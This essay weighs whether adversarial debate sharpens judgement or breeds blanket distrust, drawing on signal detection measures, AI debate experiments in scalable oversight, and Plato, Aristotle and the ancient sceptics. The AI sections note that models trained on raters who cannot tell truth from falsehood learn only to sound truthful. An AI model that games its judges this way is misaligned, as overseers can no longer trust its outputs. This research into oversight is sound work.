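# Does adversarial debate improve judgement or breed general distrust?

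## What would count as better judgement, and what as general distrust?

In adversarial debate, each side gains by winning, usually before a judge who decides between them. Lawyers argue this way in court, students do it in competitions, and schools of philosophy have trained pupils in it since antiquity. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied a version in which two AI systems argue and a person, or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. Supporters expect judges to decide more accurately once an opponent has attacked each claim. The worry that debate breeds general distrust goes back at least to Plato, who warned that people who see too many arguments fail may come to hate argument itself.

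People reject more false claims when their judgement improves, but also when they start to distrust nearly everything. The difference is that general distrust makes them reject more true claims as well. Many studies don't measure responses to true claims, so they can't distinguish the two outcomes.

It also matters whether we are assessing the judgement of the arguer, who tries to win, the judge, who must decide, or the onlooker, who only watches. Suppose a barrister spends a week defending a weak case and ends up believing it. The jury, acting as judge, hears both barristers and reaches the right verdict. A man in the public gallery leaves convinced that lawyers can prove whatever they like. The trial worked well for the jury but badly for the barrister and the man in the gallery, so evidence about how debate affects people in one role is at best weak evidence about how it affects those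 in the others.

### Two errors and two measures

A judge can err by accepting a false claim (a false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (a false rejection). Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, point out that people accept falsehoods for different reasons. Some are poor at telling true from false and make many errors of both kinds. Others accept most of what they come across, so they make many false acceptances but few false rejections. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

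Discrimination is how well a judge tells true claims from false ones, regardless of how readily the judge accepts claims in general. The acceptance threshold is how much convincing the judge needs before accepting any claim. General distrust here means that the judge's acceptance threshold rises, or the judge refuses to decide, with no gain in discrimination.

The usual way to measure the two comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception (did the listener hear a faint tone, or only noise?) and later carried over to medical diagnosis, lie detection and juries. The theory assumes that each claim strikes the judge as more or less credible. True claims seem more credible on average, but the impressions vary, so some falsehoods look better than some truths. The judge sets a bar somewhere on this scale and accepts whatever clears it. Stanislaw and Todorov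 (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and F is the share of false claims that the judge accepts. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination is d′, the distance between the average true claim and the average false claim. When d′ is 0, the judge can't tell true claims from false ones. The threshold is c, the position of the bar relative to the point halfway between those two averages. The judge leans towards accepting claims when c is negative and towards rejecting them when c is positive.

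Juries illustrate why judgement and general distrust need separate measures. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors affected how willing they were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Someone who counted only wrongful convictions could easily have concluded that one definition improved jurors' judgement.

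### A worked example

Suppose a judge sees 50 true claims and 50 false ones, and accepts 40 of the true and 20 of the false. The judge then receives one of two kinds of training. "Checking" teaches the judge to find the flaws that false claims tend to have. "Suspicion" teaches the judge that people who make claims are usually trying to deceive.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
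|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After checking | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 1.7 | 0 |
| After suspicion | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70% | 1.1 | +0.3 |

Both kinds of training halve the number of false claims that the judge accepts. But training that makes the judge more suspicious leads it to reject 10 true claims along with 10 false ones, so it is no better at telling them apart than before. A researcher who counted only rejected false claims would rate both kinds of training as equally successful.

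The last column, c, changes in both cases. After checking, the judge still accepts 80% of true claims, so in one sense the threshold for accepting a claim has not moved. But false claims now look less credible, which lowers the halfway point between true and false claims, from which c is measured. A rise in c is therefore a sign of general distrust only when d′ has not also risen.

In this example, the percentage of correct verdicts leads to the same conclusion as d′, partly because true and false claims are equally common. A University of Birmingham teaching handout gives the proportion correct in that case as 0.5 + (H − F)/2. The two measures can disagree when the mix changes. If 90 of every 100 claims are true, the untrained judge gets 78 right and the suspicious judge only 62. If 90 of every 100 are false, the suspicious judge gets 78 right and the untrained judge 62, so suspicion appears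 to improve judgement by 16 percentage points even though discrimination is the same throughout.

A higher threshold for believing claims is sensible where most claims are false, but daily life is mostly not like that. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, note that most people see more true news than false, so anything that makes them doubt all of it probably does net harm. Their example is a person who stops believing that 5G towers cause COVID-19 but also stops believing that vaccines protect against severe illness.

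People don't seem to start out especially gullible about news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants. Participants told true news from false quite well, with a gap of 1.12 between their ratings of the two on a standardised scale where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. They were also somewhat better at rating false news as false than true news as true (a difference of 0.32). If that holds outside online experiments, general distrust would add to people's existing tendency to err towards doubt.

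*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the general scepticism found in studies may be an artefact of their design, for instance when participants see more false items than true ones.

### Where the measures can go wrong

Many studies ask for a rating from 1 to 7 instead of a yes or no, and researchers then compare the average rating of true items with that of false ones. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that this comparison doesn't separate better judgement from general distrust, even though it takes true claims into account. Higham gives the example of his move from teaching in Canada, where an average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where about 62% is more typical.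 When he re-marked his first batch of British essays, he gave lower marks, although he thought no worse of any of them.

Ratings of news can shift in the same way. Higham and colleagues model raters whose ability to tell true news from false never changes. Using the ends of the scale more often is enough to widen the gap between these raters' average ratings of true and false news from about 1.0 to about 2.2. A researcher who measured discernment by this gap would conclude that it had more than doubled.

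The formula for d′ measures discrimination cleanly only if the impressions that true and false claims make both follow a normal curve, with the same spread. Where that is doubtful, researchers often use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots H against F for every position of the bar, from the strictest to the most lenient. The area beneath it is the chance that a judge who sees one true claim and one false claim side by side will pick out the true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the worked example, under the assumptions behind d′, the AUC is about 0.78 before training, 0.88 after checking and 0.78 again after suspicion.

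A single overall threshold can also hide different thresholds for different kinds of claim. Hubeny and colleagues measure what they call myside bias, a lower threshold for claims that suit one's views than for claims that don't. Someone who becomes more credulous towards their own side and more dismissive of the other could end up with the same overall c as before. This is plausible after a political debate, where most onlookers already favour a side.

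### Debate, consultancy and training by reward

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the basic form of AI debate. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither system has any reason to go easy on its opponent. The paper proposed debate as a way to train systems whose work people can't check directly. This is part of a wider problem that researchers now call scalable oversight, which is how a weaker supervisor, human or machine, can check the work of a more capable AI system.

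The debaters in recent experiments are language models. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable internal values, which developers tune until the program is good at predicting the next piece of a text. It writes by predicting one piece after another. Developers then usually train it further by reward. People or other models score its answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the internal values to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When people supply the scores, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People can't read millions of answers, so developers typically train a separate "reward model" to imitate the human raters.

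A judge's errors do more damage in training than in a single verdict. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) observes that if raters can't distinguish true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings will produce models that only sound truthful. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. That gives a trainer some reason to prefer a strict judge, but not one who rejects everything, since a model that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from.

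To find out whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues call theirs consultancy. In both arms of their experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that the judge hasn't read. In the debate arm, two people who have read the story each defend one answer, in turns of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be verified quotations from the story. After each round, the judge comments, states how probable each answer seems, and either ends the debate or asks for another round. In the consultancy arm, the judge talks to only one person who has read the story. This consultant gets twice as much space as each debater, and the experimenters assign them the wrong answer half of the time.

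Consultancy is close to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison, describing an exchange in which one model argues for an answer and the person asks questions, then decides whether to accept it. The coin toss that makes the consultant defend a falsehood is contrived, and it can make consultancy look worse than it needs to, because the consultant may have to argue for something it would never have proposed. Elasky and colleagues therefore use "open" consultancy, where a model (the proposer) defends whatever answer it came up with. Their version of debate adds a critic, which may agree or disagree with the proposer, and the judge then marks the answer right or wrong.

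These designs differ in what they can detect. When a judge has to pick one of two answers and exactly one is right, the judge can't reject both, so the design can hardly reveal general distrust. Because there is no acceptance threshold, the percentage of correct choices is a fair measure of discrimination, as long as the judge doesn't favour either answer beforehand. When the judge has to accept or reject a single answer, they can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and researchers should report both kinds of error.

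Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger model as debater with a weaker one as judge, on programming and logic problems. On three pairings, adding a critic cut the rate of false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with open consultancy, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. This matches the pattern of checking in the worked example. On the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference to the judge's overall performance.

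Language models can show the same pattern of suspicion. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested ways of protecting models from misinformation, such as warning them in advance. On one small model, three of the methods raised c by about 0.3 but changed the AUC by less than 0.005, a nearly pure case of general distrust. Some other methods did improve discrimination. On a different model, an instruction to be sceptical, without examples, raised the AUC by 0.094.

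In any design, a judge may already have known the answer, so a correct verdict after the debate does not by itself show that the debate helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore treats a record of the judge's belief before the debate as essential. Michael and colleagues address the same problem by asking about stories the judges have not read, so that judges start with almost no basis for an answer.

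### Confidence and the right to refuse

So far the judge has only said yes or no, but judges also have degrees of confidence, which can be accurate or inaccurate separately from their answers. A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims the judge gives a 70% chance turn out to be true, and likewise for other levels of confidence.

Calibration is different from discrimination. Someone who faces equal numbers of true and false claims and gives each a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. A judge can also rank claims very well from least to most credible and still be far too sure about all of them.

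Michael and colleagues gave their judges an incentive to report their confidence honestly. They scored each judge by this rule:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. Leaving aside the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct. A judge at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. At 99% the scores are −0.01 and −6.6. Because confident mistakes are penalised so heavily, a judge does best over many debates by stating what he or she really believes. The penalty for extra rounds encourages the judge to stop once another round is unlikely to help.

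Under this rule the judges were reasonably well calibrated after debates, except that when they were very sure, they were right less often than their stated confidence implied. They got 84% of debates right overall. One-sided advice, or consultancy, may lead to worse calibration than debate. In an experiment with human judges and claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that consultancy tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were correct, while confidence after debate followed correctness more closely.

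Confidence becomes important when a judge is allowed to decline. Suppose a judge gets 45 of 50 questions right when sure and 30 of 50 right when unsure, which is 75% overall. If the judge declines all the unsure questions, accuracy on the rest rises to 90%, even though the judge has learned nothing. Declining avoids 20 wrong answers but gives up 30 right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and for a doctor considering an operation it may be an excellent one.

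An accuracy figure from a judge who may decline to answer therefore means little without the share of questions answered. A judge who refused 50 questions at random would still be right about 75% of the time, so the rise to 90% shows that the judge can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. The judge's stated confidence may still be inaccurate, however. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were overconfident when they felt very sure, and such judges will make more mistakes than they expect even if they answer only when they feel that sure.

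### When not deciding is the right response

Suspending judgement means believing neither that a claim is true nor that it is false. It can look like general distrust, but it is reasonable when the evidence doesn't favour either side. It would therefore be a mistake to count every undecided listener as someone harmed by debate.

The judges in the story experiment are a good example of warranted indecision. Before hearing any argument, they put the chance of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They hadn't read the story, so any stronger opinion would have been a guess. After the debaters produced quotations and reasons, the judges changed their estimates, mostly towards the correct answer.

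Unlike better judgement, general distrust applies equally to questions with good evidence and questions with poor evidence, and it persists when good evidence arrives. An experimenter can check for this by giving judges some debates in which a quotation settles the matter and others in which nothing does, then seeing whether judges decline to decide mostly in the unsettled ones. If they decline just as often in both, they have lost the ability to decide, even if their explanations sound thoughtful.

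Some cases fall between the two and are harder to classify. A judge who knows from experience that he can't tell very skilful arguers' sound arguments from their merely clever ones may do well to ignore both, though from the outside this looks much like incapacity. I would distinguish the two by whether he would still change his mind for evidence he can check. A forced choice between two answers can't show this, because a judge who has given up on the question still has to pick one and will be right about half the time.

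## Why did ancient philosophers disagree about practice in arguing both sides?

Plato, writing in Athens in the fourth century BC, thought that people who spend their time in disputes often end up trusting no argument. His pupil Aristotle recommended practice in arguing both sides to help find the truth. Later sceptics also argued both sides, and some of them did so to avoid reaching a conclusion. These philosophers disagreed about matters of fact, such as whether the truth is easier to defend than its opposite. They also disagreed about whether it is worse to hold a mistaken belief or no belief.

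### Opposed speeches and contests of refutation

In the fifth century BC, Greek teachers called sophists charged young men for lessons in public speaking, a skill citizens needed in the courts and the assembly. Ancient writers credit Protagoras, the most famous sophist, with the claim that there are two opposed arguments on every subject. Antiphon wrote model speeches for imaginary homicide trials, two for each side in every trial. *Dissoi Logoi* ("Opposed Arguments"), an anonymous text that scholars usually date to about 400 BC, sets out both sides of questions such as whether good and bad are the same thing. One argument that they are the same is that illness is bad for the patient but good for the doctor.

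In other contests, one person took a position and the other asked short questions, trying to draw out answers that contradicted it. Plato and Aristotle called this eristic (from *eris*, strife) when the players cared only about winning. They used "dialectic" for question and answer that aimed at finding something out, though the moves could look much the same.

Plato made fun of eristic in his dialogue *Euthydemus*. Two brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, have learned to refute whatever anyone says, true or false. Euthydemus asks a boy named Clinias whether the wise or the ignorant learn, and Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that the boy will lose whichever he picks. Clinias says the wise. Euthydemus gets him to agree that learners don't yet know what they are learning, so they must be ignorant. Dionysodorus then asks which boys learn a passage when the teacher dictates it, and Clinias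 has to say that the wise ones do. Socrates points out that the Greek verb for "learn" can also mean "understand", and that each brother has used a different sense.

A method that defeats true and false answers equally often cannot distinguish between them (d′ = 0). Socrates tells Clinias that a person could master all such tricks and know no more about the world. The crowd laughs and cheers, but one onlooker later tells Socrates' friend Crito that the display shows philosophy to be worthless. Socrates advises Crito to examine philosophy itself rather than judge it by the people who practise it. This account is satire by an opponent of the sophists, so it is weak evidence of how they taught.

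### How disappointment becomes hatred of argument

Plato offers a cause for this sort of disillusionment in another dialogue, the *Phaedo* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), which is set in prison on the day of Socrates' execution. Socrates has argued that the soul outlives the body. His friends found this convincing until two of them, Simmias and Cebes, raised strong objections. Now the listeners wonder whether they are incompetent judges or whether the question has no certain answer. Even Echecrates, who was not there and hears the story later from Phaedo, asks what argument anyone can rely on after this.

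Socrates calls the danger misology, or hatred of argument, and compares it with misanthropy. The misanthrope starts by trusting someone completely without knowing much about people, then finds that his friend is dishonest. After this happens several times, he decides that nobody is honest. If he had understood people, he would have expected a few to be very good, a few to be very bad and most to fall in between.

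Misology develops in a similar way. Someone with no skill in judging arguments accepts one as true and later comes to think it false, "whether it really is so or not", as Socrates puts it. After this has happened several times, he is frustrated and gladly blames arguments rather than his own lack of skill, and he hates them for the rest of his life. Socrates thinks that people who have spent their time arguing both sides are especially at risk, and that they are proud of the result because they believe they alone have discovered that nothing is sound.

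Socrates' phrase "whether it really is so or not" matters because the person may have been right to accept the first argument and wrong to drop it. Someone who can't judge arguments can't judge refutations either. With more disputes he changes his mind more often but gets no better at telling which changes were warranted, so he ends up with general distrust. Jacquette (2014), in *Socrates on the Moral Mischief of Misology*, also traces this distrust to alternately believing and refuting arguments, which suggests that one defeat would do little harm.

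Socrates' diagnosis of misology, the hatred of argument, depends on there being sound arguments to find. He says only that misology would be sad if some true and learnable system of argument exists. If none exists, the misologist has reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. Plato believed in such a system, but the sceptics who later led his school doubted that anyone had found it.

Socrates also admits that he is in a poor state to judge. He is about to die and would like the soul to be immortal, so he fears he is arguing just to win. Even while warning about disputes, he treats opposition as a safeguard. He asks his friends to care little about him and much more about the truth, and to oppose him wherever they think he is wrong.

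### Plato's remedy

In Plato's *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated in the 1930s, Socrates describes a similar collapse, this time of moral beliefs. He imagines an adopted son who discovers that the couple who raised him are not his real parents, and who can't find the real ones. The son stops honouring the couple and listens to flatterers instead. Socrates compares him to a young man brought up with convictions about what is just and honourable. When a questioner asks the young man what the honourable is, he gives the answer he was taught. The questioner refutes him again and again, until he believes that what he called honourable is no more honourable than shameful. He can't find better principles by himself, so he follows his desires.

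Refutation of this kind shows that a person's answers conflict, but not which of them is false, and it offers no replacement. A young man who drops a true belief because he couldn't defend it has made a false rejection.

According to Socrates, when boys first discover disputation, they treat it as a sport and tear at everyone they meet, like puppies. After winning and losing many arguments, they fall into a "violent distrust" of everything they used to believe, and other people think worse of them and of philosophy. Plato therefore expects the practice to harm onlookers as well as arguers.

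Plato's remedy is to start dialectic late. Children study arithmetic, geometry and astronomy through play rather than compulsion. At twenty, selected students begin to work out how these subjects connect. At thirty, those with the steadiest characters go on to five years of dialectic, followed by fifteen years in military commands and other offices. Plato does not object to refutation itself. In the same book, Socrates says that nobody knows what the good is unless they can defend their account of it against every test, as if in battle.

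Plato's remedy changes several things at once, including age, character, mathematical knowledge and length of training, so if it worked, nobody could tell which of them had protected the students. Plato also gives no cases, though he knew of some possible ones. In his *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury that rich young men imitated his questioning, and that the people they exposed grew angry with Socrates himself.

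In the *Sophist*, which Shorey takes to be a later work, Plato views refutation more favourably. He says that people who see that their opinions conflict become angry with themselves and gentler towards others. The misologist has much the same experience but gets angry with arguments instead. Together, the two dialogues suggest that the effect of refutation depends a lot on whether people blame themselves or the arguments.

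### Aristotle's case for practice

Aristotle studied in Plato's school, the Academy, for about twenty years and came to a more hopeful view. His *Topics*, a manual of dialectic, lists three uses for the art: mental training, casual conversation and the sciences. He says it helps in the sciences because someone who can raise difficulties on both sides of a question will more easily detect "the truth and error" in it. In the *Metaphysics*, he compares a difficulty to a knot, which nobody can untie without knowing it is there. He adds that a person is better placed to judge after listening to every rival argument, much as a court listens to both parties in a lawsuit.

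Aristotle has in mind a person who works through both cases before deciding, whereas the boys in the *Republic* want to beat someone in argument. He recognises this difference near the end of the *Topics*, where he advises readers not to argue with everyone or practise on the man in the street, since with some people an argument is bound to turn bad. In Aristotle's view, practice helps a person judge by showing him what follows from each position, but choosing correctly between them also takes natural ability.

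Aristotle argues in the *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers are at fault. He thinks students should learn to argue either side so they can see the facts clearly and answer unfair opponents, not so they can persuade anyone of what is wrong. In his view, the facts don't support both sides equally well, because true and better positions are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in".

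The first advantage helps the arguer and the second influences the judge, and a speaker can have one without the other. For example, an engineer may have a short proof that a bridge is safe, but no juror can follow it. Aristotle supports the claim by saying that people have enough natural instinct for the truth and usually arrive at it. Some AI researchers now make a related bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

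In the same chapter, Aristotle suggests that bad procedure or a bad audience can cancel the truth's advantage. Because jurors decide other people's affairs, they may listen for their own satisfaction and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". He compares stirring a judge's anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and therefore approves of the Areopagus, an Athenian court that forbade speakers to stray from the point. He also says that some audiences can't be taught, even by a speaker with exact knowledge.

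His claim is also hard to refute as it stands, because any wrong verdict can be blamed on the speakers. A fair test would be to assign equally skilled speakers to sides by lot and see whether the true side wins more often.

Aristotle answers the complaint that speakers can misuse their skill by pointing out that people can also misuse strength, health, wealth and generalship. He says that purpose, not ability, makes someone a sophist. This is a good defence against the charge that rhetoric is wicked, but it doesn't address Plato's worry that the practice changes the person who practises. Plato feared that people who argue both sides would come to doubt that anything is true, and training for strength has no similar effect.

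### The sceptical Academy

In the third century BC the Academy turned sceptical under a new head, Arcesilaus. His main opponents were the Stoics, who thought that a wise person could avoid every error by assenting only to "cognitive impressions", perceptions so clear and distinct that nothing false could produce them. In reply, the Academics cited dreams, madness and identical twins. Someone may see one twin clearly and still take him for the other, so no impression guarantees its own truth. Since the Stoics also held that the wise never settle for mere opinion, the Academics concluded that the wise must suspend judgement about everything.

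The Academics may not have believed this themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) explains that they drew on their opponents' own doctrines, so they may only have been showing the Stoics what Stoicism implied. Ancient writers also disagree about why the school argued both sides. Some describe it as a way to discover the truth, others as a way to bring about suspension of judgement. An inquirer hopes that one side will prove stronger, but someone who wants suspension of judgement needs the sides to be equally strong, and so has a motive to help whichever side is losing.

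### Carneades at Rome

The most famous story about arguing both sides concerns Carneades, a later head of the Academy. In 155 BC Athens sent him to Rome with two other philosophers to appeal against a fine. According to tradition, he gave a lecture in favour of justice one day and one against it the next. More than four centuries later, the Christian writer Lactantius reported one of the arguments against justice, that if the Romans wanted to be just, they would have to return everything they had conquered and go back to living in huts.

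Historians have good evidence for the embassy but not for the lectures. Cicero, the Roman statesman and lawyer, wrote about them a century afterwards in *De re publica*, a fictional conversation in which a character called Philus speaks against justice. *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus* (1999) notes that Philus says he is following Carneades' second speech. Lactantius took his material from Cicero, so he is not an independent witness. Plutarch, in his *Life of Cato the Elder*, describes Carneades' large audiences but does not mention a pair of speeches on justice.

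Goh (2018), in *Scepticism at the Birth of Satire*, reports that the historian J. G. F. Powell thinks Cicero invented Carneades' two lectures on justice. Goh allows that this is possible but finds it plausible that the story began soon after Carneades visited Rome. Goh also discusses the earliest evidence of Carneades' reputation there, a line the satirist Lucilius wrote after Carneades died in 129/8 BC. In it the god Neptune says that a problem would remain unsolved even if the underworld sent Carneades back. The joke works only if the audience knew Carneades as a brilliant arguer, but it doesn't show that he gave the lectures.

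Even if Carneades gave the speeches, nobody recorded that they made Romans distrustful. In Plutarch's account, the young men of the city are so enthusiastic that they give up their other pleasures for philosophy. It is Cato, an elderly senator, who fears that they will value speaking over fighting and wants the envoys gone because they can persuade people of anything. Cicero also reverses the order of the speeches. Carneades, if the story is true, ended with the attack on justice, but in Cicero's version Philus attacks justice first and another character, Laelius, then defends it, so readers finish with the defence.

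### Cicero and the most probable view

Cicero had studied under Philo of Larissa, one of the last heads of the Academy, and he thought arguing both sides was the best way to form an opinion. In the *Academica* he says the purpose of Academic debate is to draw out what is true or comes closest to it. In the *Tusculan Disputations* he says he likes the practice because it is the only way to find the most probable view on each question and the best training for a speaker. By "probable" he meant persuasive or worthy of approval, not a numerical probability. He also says that Academics kept their opinions to themselves so that pupils would follow reason rather than authority.

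Cicero's own practice was less even-handed. In most of the *Tusculans*, a listener proposes a thesis, for example that death is an evil, and Cicero argues against it at length while the listener concedes.

In *Against the Academics* (AD 386), Augustine objected that people who don't know the truth can't say what resembles it. He compared them to a man who says a son looks just like his father without ever having seen the father. An Academic could reply that judges can often see which of two accounts better fits everything else they have observed, without first knowing which is true. The reply is fair as long as most of what they have observed is accurate.

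### Sextus Empiricus and the search for calm

Sextus Empiricus, a doctor who probably lived in the second or third century AD, belonged to a rival group of sceptics called Pyrrhonists. In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* he defines scepticism as an ability to set appearances and arguments against one another. The opposed sides seem equally strong, so the sceptic suspends judgement, and calm follows. Sextus compares this to a story about the painter Apelles, who couldn't get the foam on a horse's mouth right, gave up and threw his sponge at the picture. The mark it left looked like foam. Sceptics had hoped to become calm by settling questions, and found calm only after they gave up.

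When a sceptic meets an argument he can't answer, Sextus has him reflect that the argument was just as good before anyone had thought of it, so an equally strong reply may exist that nobody has found yet. This reasoning works equally well against sound and unsound arguments. Someone who applied it consistently would suspend judgement as often on well-supported theories as on poorly supported ones, which is a sign of general distrust. Sextus also compares the sceptic to a doctor who gives mild remedies for mild complaints, because the sceptic uses weak arguments on people who are only slightly attached to their theories and strong ones on the rest. He chooses an argument more for its effect on the listener than for its quality.

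Sextus still differs from Plato's misologist. He suspends judgement about theories of what lies behind appearances, but accepts that honey tastes sweet to him. He criticises people who assert that nothing can be known, which is roughly what the misologist believes. He also says that sceptics go on inquiring. But if they always build up the weaker side until it matches the stronger, they will not find anything.

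### Can someone who suspends judgement act?

The standard objection to both groups of sceptics was that a person who suspends judgement about everything can't act. In another work, *Against Colotes*, Plutarch discusses an everyday version of this objection, in which critics ask why the sceptic goes to the bath and not to a mountain, or walks to the door and not to the wall. The Stoics supported the objection with a theory that action requires assent. A person has an impression that there is a door, assents to it, and only then feels the impulse to walk through.

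Arcesilaus replied that an impression and an impulse are enough for action, and that a sceptic can be guided by what is reasonable. His reply draws heavily on Stoic ideas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have wanted to show the Stoics that their own system could explain how a sceptic acts.

Carneades had a fuller answer, which was that people can follow impressions that are plausible (*pithanon* in Greek) and check them as far as the situation allows. In Sextus' report, a man enters a dark room, sees a coil on the floor and takes it for a snake. He jumps over it, which is sensible on a first impression. Then he looks back and sees that it isn't moving, which suggests a rope. But snakes can be stiff and still in winter, so he prods it with a stick. It doesn't stir, and he is now fairly sure it is a rope.

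The number of checks should depend on the time available and the stakes. Sextus compares this to questioning witnesses: people question one on a small matter and several on a larger one, and on the most serious matters they test each witness's story against the others. Someone who follows this rule demands more evidence when a mistake would be more serious, and can still tell a rope from a snake. Carneades accepted that no amount of checking removes all risk of error. Because the checks work by comparing one impression with others, they would help less when a judge's only information comes from the arguers.

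Carneades' followers disagreed about what the theory meant, as Barnes (1998) notes. Clitomachus, his pupil and eventual successor, held that the wise follow plausible impressions without ever assenting to them. Philo favoured another view Carneades had defended, in which the wise do form opinions but remember that they may be wrong. Both views allow the sceptic to act. But if following an impression amounts to believing it, Clitomachus' sceptic has stopped suspending judgement, and if it doesn't, it is hard to say what belief would add, since the man jumps over the coil either way.

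Sextus relied less on checks. His sceptic eats when hungry, follows local laws and customs, and practises a trade, without believing that any of this is correct. That is enough for an ordinary life, but it gives the sceptic little reason to think any custom needs changing.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Plato's account predicts that beginners will start to reject sound arguments along with unsound ones as they win, lose and change their minds, and that older or better-prepared students will do this less. A researcher could test this by asking students to judge both kinds of argument before and after a course in disputation, and comparing them with students who took a different course. Aristotle's view implies that practice in arguing both sides makes people better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Both predictions could be true if practice helps a thirty-year-old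 who knows some mathematics and harms a boy of sixteen, or if it helps the judge and harms the arguer. Researchers could also test whether suspending judgement makes people calmer, but a positive result would not show that the opposing arguments were equally strong.

Experiments can't settle how many true beliefs are worth giving up to avoid one false one, and ancient philosophers disagreed about it. The Stoics thought a single mere opinion unworthy of a wise person, while Philo would accept some mistakes in order to have opinions at all. They also differed in what they hoped for or feared from argument. Sextus wanted calm, while Socrates in the *Phaedo* says that nothing worse can happen to a person than to hate argument. If a year of disputation left pupils with no view about justice and untroubled by the lack, Sextus would count the year a success, but Plato would object that they had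 been allowed to start too young.

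## What did later schools of disputation and debate report about their students?

The practice of arguing both sides outlived the ancient schools. Medieval universities required students to dispute before they could graduate, Tibetan monasteries still train monks this way, and American colleges made debate a competitive sport. For centuries, the only evidence of how this training affected students was testimony from people who had gone through it or avoided it. Many of them thought it did harm, and some of their complaints closely resemble Plato's.

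### Medieval disputation

Universities used disputation in every faculty, from arts to medicine, as Weyers notes in *La 'disputatio' à la Faculté des arts de Paris (1200-1350 environ)*. A master set a question, usually a yes-or-no question. One student, the respondent, defended an answer, and one or more opponents attacked it. Opponents tried to get the respondent to grant propositions that together implied the opposite of his thesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*.

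Greek dialectic had worked in much the same way, but the universities added a final step, the master's "determination", often given on a later day. He answered the question, explained his reasons, and dealt with the arguments for the other side. CLT's *Medieval Disputation* quotes the historian Bernardo Bazán's definition, in which the master "must come to a doctrinal solution", and doing so confirms him in his role.

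Written works kept a similar order, which the University of Notre Dame's *The structure of a medieval quaestio* sets out. For example, when Thomas Aquinas asks in his *Summa Theologiae* whether God exists, he begins with objections, including that an infinitely good God would leave no room for evil. He then quotes scripture on the other side, gives his own arguments that God exists, and replies to each objection, so his readers met serious arguments for atheism together with answers to them.

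The master's determination probably protected students from the suspension of judgement that Sextus Empiricus recommended. It also makes the method's success hard to assess, because a student who agreed with the master afterwards might have weighed the arguments or simply deferred to him. Students who deferred to a master when he was wrong also spread his mistake.

The disputations called *obligationes* aimed at consistency rather than truth, and the two sides could start from a thesis that both knew to be false. A respondent in Paris might agree to maintain that he was in Rome, and then had to answer further questions without contradicting himself. This could make a student quick to see what follows from a thesis without making him any better at telling whether the thesis was true.

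### Tibetan monastic debate

The scholar Georges Dreyfus trained for fifteen years as a Tibetan Buddhist monk and describes the experience in a memoir, reviewed in Waggish's *The Sound of Two Hands Clapping*. In a Tibetan debate, the defender sits while the challenger stands over him and claps as he makes each point. The defender has only a few permitted answers. He can accept the point, say the reason given for it is false, or say the conclusion doesn't follow from the reason.

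Suppose a beginner, as defender, accepts that every colour is red. The challenger replies that the colour of a white conch shell must then be red, because it is a colour. The defender can't deny that it is a colour, and having accepted the rule, he can't deny that the conclusion follows. If he accepts the conclusion, he is saying that white is red. So he has to give up the rule, often while the challenger makes fun of him. The challenger needn't believe anything he puts forward and only has to find questions that lead to a contradiction, while the defender must answer for the truth of whatever he accepts.

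*What is Debate for?* (Dreyfus, 2008) contrasts this combative style with the Indian tradition, which preferred arguments that prove a thesis. Dreyfus also argues that the rules don't fully explain the practice, because debaters perform as well as reason, and humour matters a great deal. A good joke can presumably unsettle a defender whose position is sound, so winning doesn't reliably show that a debater is right.

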